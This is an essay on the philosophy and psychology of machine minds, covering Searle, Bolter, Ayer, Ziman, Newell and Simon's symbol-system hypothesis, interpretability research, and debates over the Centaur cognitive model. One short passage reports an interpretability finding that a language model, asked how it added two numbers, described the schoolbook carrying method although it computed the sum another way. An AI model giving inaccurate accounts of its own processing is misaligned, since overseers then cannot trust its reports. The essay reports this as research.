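Searle's more general point is that people confuse simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a five-alarm fire burns nothing down, and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. He saw no reason why simulated understanding should be any more real. The comparison is effective, but it depends on the example. A computer that simulates a clerk adding up a bill actually adds it up. Searle's argument requires understanding to be more like a fire than like a sum, and his examples can't show that it is.

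The argument also applies to language models, because a person could in principle do their arithmetic with a pencil, even though nobody wrote their rules by hand. To produce one word or part of a word with LLaMa-3.1-405B, the man in the room would need to do roughly one multiplication for each of the model's 405 billion numbers, which would take about thirteen thousand years at one per second. This doesn't change the argument's logic, but it makes an intuition based on picturing a man at a desk harder to trust.

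### Right, and likely to lose

Bolter found Searle's clerk "a touching, rather Kafkaesque figure" and thought the argument correct "by the standards of analytic philosophy". The imagined program produces the visible results of understanding but offers no theory of the mental acts behind them. Bolter wrote that AI had abandoned common sense by treating the two as the same.

Bolter also noticed that Searle had not persuaded the programmers, and he thought this was because they judged a program by what it did, as Minsky's definition of AI had encouraged them to. Every programmer is also tempted to confuse simulation with duplication, because the same computer can imitate a jet engine, a city's traffic or a colony of bacteria. Someone who spends the day changing the conditions and rerunning the program gets used to asking what will happen and asks less about deep causes.

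Bolter therefore thought that AI might win the debate "simply by sweeping away its opponents". As more people worked in this way, they might come to accept that knowledge is the manipulation of symbols by formal rules. Philosophers would find that unsatisfactory. But Plato, the Christian theologians and Descartes had each changed the question of what knowledge is, and technologists might now change it again.

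This prediction is about opinion and has no bearing on whether Searle was right. Turing had made a similar prediction alongside his better-known forecast, that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Usage has changed, and AI companies now routinely describe the text that a model writes before its answer as "thinking" or "reasoning". But anyone who says that the model really thinks can still expect an argument, so Searle's opponents have prevailed more clearly in usage than in the debate itself.

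### Ayer's defence of the test

Ayer took nearly the opposite position to Searle's in The New York Review of Books, though he didn't discuss Searle there. He didn't know where to look for a criterion of understanding other than the ability to pass something like the Turing test. He didn't think a machine's being programmed was a decisive objection, because people also start with a genetic code and then learn language and most of what they know from others. Nor did he think it mattered that a machine is an artifact, since a child who developed in a test tube would be one too and might grow up to behave like everyone else.

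The Chinese room looks like a counterexample, because the man passes the test in Chinese without understanding the language. Ayer could answer that the man would fail a slightly different test, because he couldn't say in English what the story was about. But this shows only that the man doesn't understand. The dispute is about whether the program understands, and Ayer's only evidence that it does is the Chinese answers, which he would accept and Searle would not.

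Ayer felt that he was "disposing of the problem too easily". He could extend the word "intelligence" to machines without much trouble, but he found it difficult to credit them with feelings or treat them as moral agents. He compared this with the problem of how anyone knows that other people have minds. Their behaviour doesn't prove that they are conscious, but the assumption explains so much that he never seriously doubted it. If a machine behaved in all the same ways, people could deny it consciousness only because of its origin or its material, and he thought neither was a good enough reason.

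Language models expose a weakness in this argument. Ayer believes in other minds because they best explain what people do, but what a language model does could also be explained by its having learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to spot the machine. They suggest this is because the training text is full of descriptions of experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. A machine's origin may not rule out an inner life, but it does affect how much the machine's talk about one proves.

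### Why both men called the question sterile

Ayer and Bolter both called the question of whether machines can think "sterile", but they meant different things. Ayer argued in the 1930s that a statement about the world is meaningless unless some observation could count for or against it. If a machine has passed every test of understanding, he sees nothing left to find out, so the question is empty. Turing similarly called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

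Bolter couldn't say this, because he thought Searle had given a correct answer by the standards of philosophy. He considered the debate unproductive because philosophers and programmers judged by different standards, so neither could convince the other. He preferred to ask where the comparison between mind and computer works and where it fails, which people can investigate without first agreeing on what thinking is.

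### A test of writing

Bolter returned to the test in *Writing Space* (1991), a book about the computer as a new medium for writing. According to the contents list in the online journal Kairos, chapter 10, "Artificial Intelligence", has sections called "Artificial writing", "Searching for the author" and "The writing test revisited". The headings suggest that Bolter now saw Turing's game as a test of written text. That view fits the game well, since the interrogator never meets the players and has to infer an author from typed words.

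It also fits the book's wider argument. Huxor (1992), in *Writing the Mind*, cites Bolter for the idea that computing is a way of writing, and quotes his claim that "the mind is the creation of writing". Huxor himself goes further, arguing that AI is a form of writing and that people should stop asking whether the computer is behaving intelligently and ask whether its author is. That was a good question about an expert system, whose rules came from a few identifiable people, but it is much harder to apply to a language model trained on the words of millions.

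The experiments give this reading some support. When Jones and Bergen asked interrogators to explain their choices, they most often cited linguistic style (27% of cases), such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase. Bolter had dropped the AI chapter from the revised edition of *Writing Space* in 2001, more than twenty years before a program passed the test.

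## The mind as an information processor: the researchers' case and Bolter's objections

AI researchers thought their programs were more than analogies for the mind. In the Daedalus essay, Bolter reports their claim that only AI could offer a precise and testable model of memory, learning, language or inference. A psychologist can write that one memory "leads to" another and leave the details vague, but a programmer has to spell out every step or the program won't run. The programmer can then compare the program's behavior with people's.

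Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), turned this practice into a general claim about intelligence. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols (physical patterns), expressions built from them, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that people could organize any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent.

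They offered two main kinds of evidence. AI researchers picked tasks that seemed to need intelligence and wrote programs that could do them. Psychologists recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote programs to reproduce the steps. Newell and Simon took many of the mechanisms in their General Problem Solver from such recordings. They also stressed that a program's workings can be inspected, so when it fails, the researcher can see why, often after only a few runs.

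They also argued that nobody had proposed an equally specific alternative, but this argument was weaker because it would hold only until somebody did.

In a passage Bolter quotes, Minsky concluded from the same work that "intelligence" denotes little more than "performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". Someone who looks for the intelligence in a program finds routines that call other routines, down to trivial steps. Minsky suspected that the mind would also seem less mysterious once people understood how it was put together.

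### A trip to the shops

Bolter shows what such a program contains by sketching one that stores knowledge about shopping. The programmer draws a circle labelled "shopping", adds circles for the kinds of shopping, divides each kind into smaller actions, and connects the circles with lines. One person's memories of shopping can also have circles. The table gives a cut-down version, with a coat added.

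| Circle | Lines lead down to |
|---|---|
| shopping | shopping for food; shopping for clothes |
| shopping for food | drive to the store; get a basket; load it with vegetables |
| shopping for clothes | drive to the store; try on a coat |
| drive to the store | start the car; pull out of the driveway; turn onto the main street |

Suppose someone asks whether buying vegetables involves starting a car. The program finds the circle for loading vegetables and follows the line up to "shopping for food", then down through "drive to the store" to "start the car". It has found a path, so it answers yes.

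Asked whether buying vegetables involves trying on a coat, the program searches everything below "shopping for food", finds no coat and answers no. The programmer has to specify where the search stops, because if it went up one more level, to "shopping", it could go down another branch, reach the coat and answer yes.

This procedure does not depend on what a vegetable is. The programmer could replace the word with "X17" throughout the program, including the part that reads the questions, and the program would follow the same path. Bolter writes that each circle is a formal symbol "having no meaning in itself" and that all the meaning is in the connections. Newell and Simon recall that colleagues in the 1950s found this strange. They would look at the lists in an early program, see only symbols that pointed to other symbols, and ask where the data were.

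Newell and Simon thought symbols could have meaning. By their definition, a symbol designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The "car" circle in the shopping program hardly qualifies, because the program never deals with a car, but the same circle would qualify in a program that steers one. Bolter's point is therefore right about programs that only read stories and answer questions, but it doesn't apply to every symbolic program.

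### Model or metaphor

Bolter denied that an AI program is a model in the physicist's sense. A physicist may compare electric current to water in a pipe, or an atom to a tiny solar system, but these comparisons are optional. The theory consists of equations and their interpretation, which a physicist can explore with pencil and paper. A computer may help, but some equations are too complicated or otherwise unsuitable for it.

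An AI researcher never runs into that last problem, because he starts with the computer in mind. He accepts only a step-by-step procedure that works on digital information as an explanation of the mind. For the researcher, Bolter wrote, "the computer (running the particular program) is the model". Bolter found nothing duller than a prose description of an AI program, which became interesting only when it ran on a computer. He concluded that AI rests on "a technological metaphor rather than a scientific model".

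Part of this objection is weak. A program is an abstract procedure that a person can carry out by hand, as Bolter accepts when he retells Searle's story of the man who follows a program's rules on paper. Reading a program may be dull, but a page of physics equations is also dull to most people who aren't physicists.

The point about starting with the computer is much better. A researcher who considers only computable theories can discover that a particular program is wrong about the mind, but not that the mind isn't a computer. Newell and Simon insisted that their hypothesis "could indeed be false". They also compared it to the germ theory of disease, which doctors kept after discovering that many diseases have no germ, because it helped them decide what kind of cause to look for. That is a good defence of a research strategy, but if every failed program is only a reason to write another,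 it is hard to say what result would have made Newell and Simon give up the hypothesis.

### What the graph leaves out

Bolter also objects that the graph has no depth. Freud pictured the mind as a struggle between reason and instinct, with the instinctual part, the id, buried under the more rational layers. A psychoanalyst searching for repressed childhood memories never finishes, because no one can uncover the whole id. In an AI program, Bolter writes, "the mind is a graph", which leaves out anything hidden or unverbalized. The graph can include circles for feelings, but only if the programmer explicitly links them to other circles. Some researchers wrote programs that simulated paranoia, which they treated as a special and perhaps diseased kind of information processing.

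Minsky distrusted talk of depth, and remarked that a theorem seems trivial once someone really understands its proof. Bolter replied that physicists have the opposite experience, and find subatomic particles stranger the more they learn about them. He granted that AI researchers do "reach bottom" almost at once when they turn a human experience into a data structure. One could add that they reach it so soon because they designed the structure themselves.

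Bolter's comparison with Freud shows that the two pictures of the mind differ, but he gives no evidence that Freud's is the true one. His stronger objection is in the word "unverbalized." Most people can recognize a friend's face or tell that a sentence sounds wrong without being able to say how, so a programmer who has to write down every rule can't write down the rules for doing these things.

Bolter called the computer an imperfect mirror of human nature, one that magnifies the abilities that look most like information processing and shrinks the rest.

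### Ziman's reply

In the book, Bolter also complained that a digital program is "discrete, conventional, finite, isolated", while the world is none of these things. Ziman answered in the London Review of Books that the same is true of every scientific theory, because theorists must choose which features to represent, draw boundaries, and turn approximations into exact formulas. A scientist who uses a computer to explore the consequences of a theory is doing what Newton did with calculus and long arithmetic.

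This is a good answer to the complaint that programs leave things out. A theory of memory that leaves out grief may still be a good theory of memory. But the answer doesn't address the complaint that AI researchers consider only computable theories. Ziman partly concedes that complaint when he says that a scientist who works by simulation is bound to choose models that are easy to compute and to represent nature in terms of them.

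Ziman also agreed with Bolter that simulation is superficial, and took weather forecasting as his example. The computer works out temperature, pressure and wind at thousands of points and produces a good map of the weather two days ahead. A forecaster sees on the map that a front has moved in from the Atlantic. The computer could report the front only if people had defined a front for it, because it works at its "own prescribed level of generality". This was a fair description of most programs in 1984, but it no longer is, because engineers now train neural networks to find patterns that nobody has defined for them.

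### Networks that nobody labelled

Bolter wrote that the hope of reproducing the brain's network of neurons "was never fulfilled". Minsky had similarly predicted in 1961 that brain-like networks with little built-in structure would never come close to competing with deliberately designed programs at solving problems.

*Language models and psychological sciences* (2023) connects today's language models, which are also neural networks, with the associative networks of earlier psychology, so these models have something in common with the shopping graph. But engineers don't draw a circle for vegetables or decide which part of the network will stand for them. They train the network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and the training adjusts billions of numerical connections.

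This weakens the symbol system hypothesis's claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. Newell and Simon meant that an intelligent computer would work by storing and manipulating symbols that designate things, which is a stronger claim than that some computer could be intelligent. People can argue about whether anything inside a language model fits that description, but engineers didn't have to put it there, and the specific alternative that was missing in 1976 now exists.

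It also means that the builders of a language model can read every number in it and still not know how it produces an answer. A language model fits Minsky's definition of intelligence about as well as anything could, since people respect its performance and don't understand it.

Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside such networks. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then look at what activates each feature and name it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* mentions scientists who applied the method to a network trained on recordings of brain activity, and remarks that science now needs "scientific models of our scientific models".

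In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used a related method on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had it complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its output was "Austin". They found that features inside the model that responded to Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

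The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin looks a lot like a path through Bolter's shopping graph, but the researchers wrote the labels afterwards, as guesses about what the features did, and tested them by intervening. This work was closer to biology than to programming. They reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Another of their examples bears on the objection about depth. Asked to add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer along one path and worked out its last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The system thus has a process that its own words don't reveal, though this process has nothing to do with repression or instinct. Bolter was right that a graph written out by hand can't contain such hidden processes, but he was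 wrong to treat this as a limit of the computer.

### A model of ten million choices

Psychologists are now debating Bolter's argument about imitation and explanation in relation to a model called Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur from Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B, as they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including what each of the 60,092 participants saw and chose, for a total of more than ten million choices. They then trained the model to predict these choices, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's.

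Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. One changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, another added a third option to a two-option gambling game, and another used logic problems. The table shows the typical probability each model gave to people's actual choices, converted from the reported logarithms.

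| Test | Centaur | Specialized psychological model | Llama without the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 57% | 56% |
| Magic-carpet story | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| Third option added | 66% | 38% | 54% |
| Logic problems | 19% | none | 15% |

Centaur beat the specialized model in all but one of the experiments for which the team had such a model. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack called Centaur "pretty impressive" and said it was the first model to do all these kinds of task like a human subject.

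The comparison somewhat favors Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit the older models to one person at a time, while here each model had to use the same settings for everyone.

### Does Centaur behave like a person?

Namazova and colleagues also distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole series of choices. Suppose a game has two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap after fifty turns. A model that repeats the player's last choice will predict most turns correctly, because players mostly stick with what works. But if the model plays by itself, it will keep choosing the same machine after the swap.

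When Centaur played this game alone, it adapted less well than the ordinary Llama, though it had been better at prediction. In some runs it never switched. The "player" in this comparison was a simple learning program, not a person. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur did worse than a specialized model at both predicting people and behaving like them.

The two teams disagree about a task in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, scored about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't respond to the number of turns as people do. Both results may be correct because the teams measured different things, but matching people's average score is easier than matching how they respond to the number of turns.

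Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at Bristol, found stranger behaviour. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could give reaction times of one millisecond, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a repost of a *Science* news story.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur was using the instructions at all. They took the four tasks on which it did best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialized models on all four. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still outperformed them on two.

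Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. The result with the false instruction is less damaging than they suggest, since the people in the data never received that instruction and a good predictor of their choices should ignore it. The result with only the choices left is stronger evidence, because it shows that a model can get a winning score without any information about the task. Still, Centaur did best with the full text. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the broader programme was "not refuted" but that the burden of proof had shifted.

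### Would a perfect Centaur explain anything?

Better training could fix the problems with the digits and the slot machines. Bowers's team makes a more basic objection in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025): "Successful prediction does not imply successful explanation." An analogue clock and a digital clock can show the same time but work differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, by Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), adds some evidence. On one well-known decision task, other language models given only a description of the task's structure fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did. If several different systems fit the same choices, the fit can't show which of them works like a mind.

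Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make this criticism most convincingly in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of memory should rule out some patterns of recall. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or long lists to be recalled better than short ones. Centaur could learn either pattern if it were in the data, so its success does little to explain why human memory is the way it is.

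Orr and colleagues defend the tradition of Newell, who wanted a unified theory of the mind with explicit mechanisms. Somewhat ironically, Bolter had accused that tradition of producing "the same visible results without worrying about causes". The charge was unfair to Newell and Simon, who studied how people solved problems and proposed particular steps that others could check. It fits Centaur much better. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a wider shift in psychology from explanatory models to predictive ones, so Bolter's description may fit the psychology of the 2020s better than that of his own time.

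Binz and colleagues respond by using the predictor to find an explanation. They took an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert's rating to break ties. The team turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three rules in the original study but worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

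They then looked at the choices Centaur had predicted but the formula had missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a better expert. So the team dropped the strict tie-break and averaged two scores, one that counts all the experts equally and one that gives each expert half the weight of the one ranked above. The new formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. It is also short enough to work through with a pencil, as Bolter said a physicist could do with his equations.
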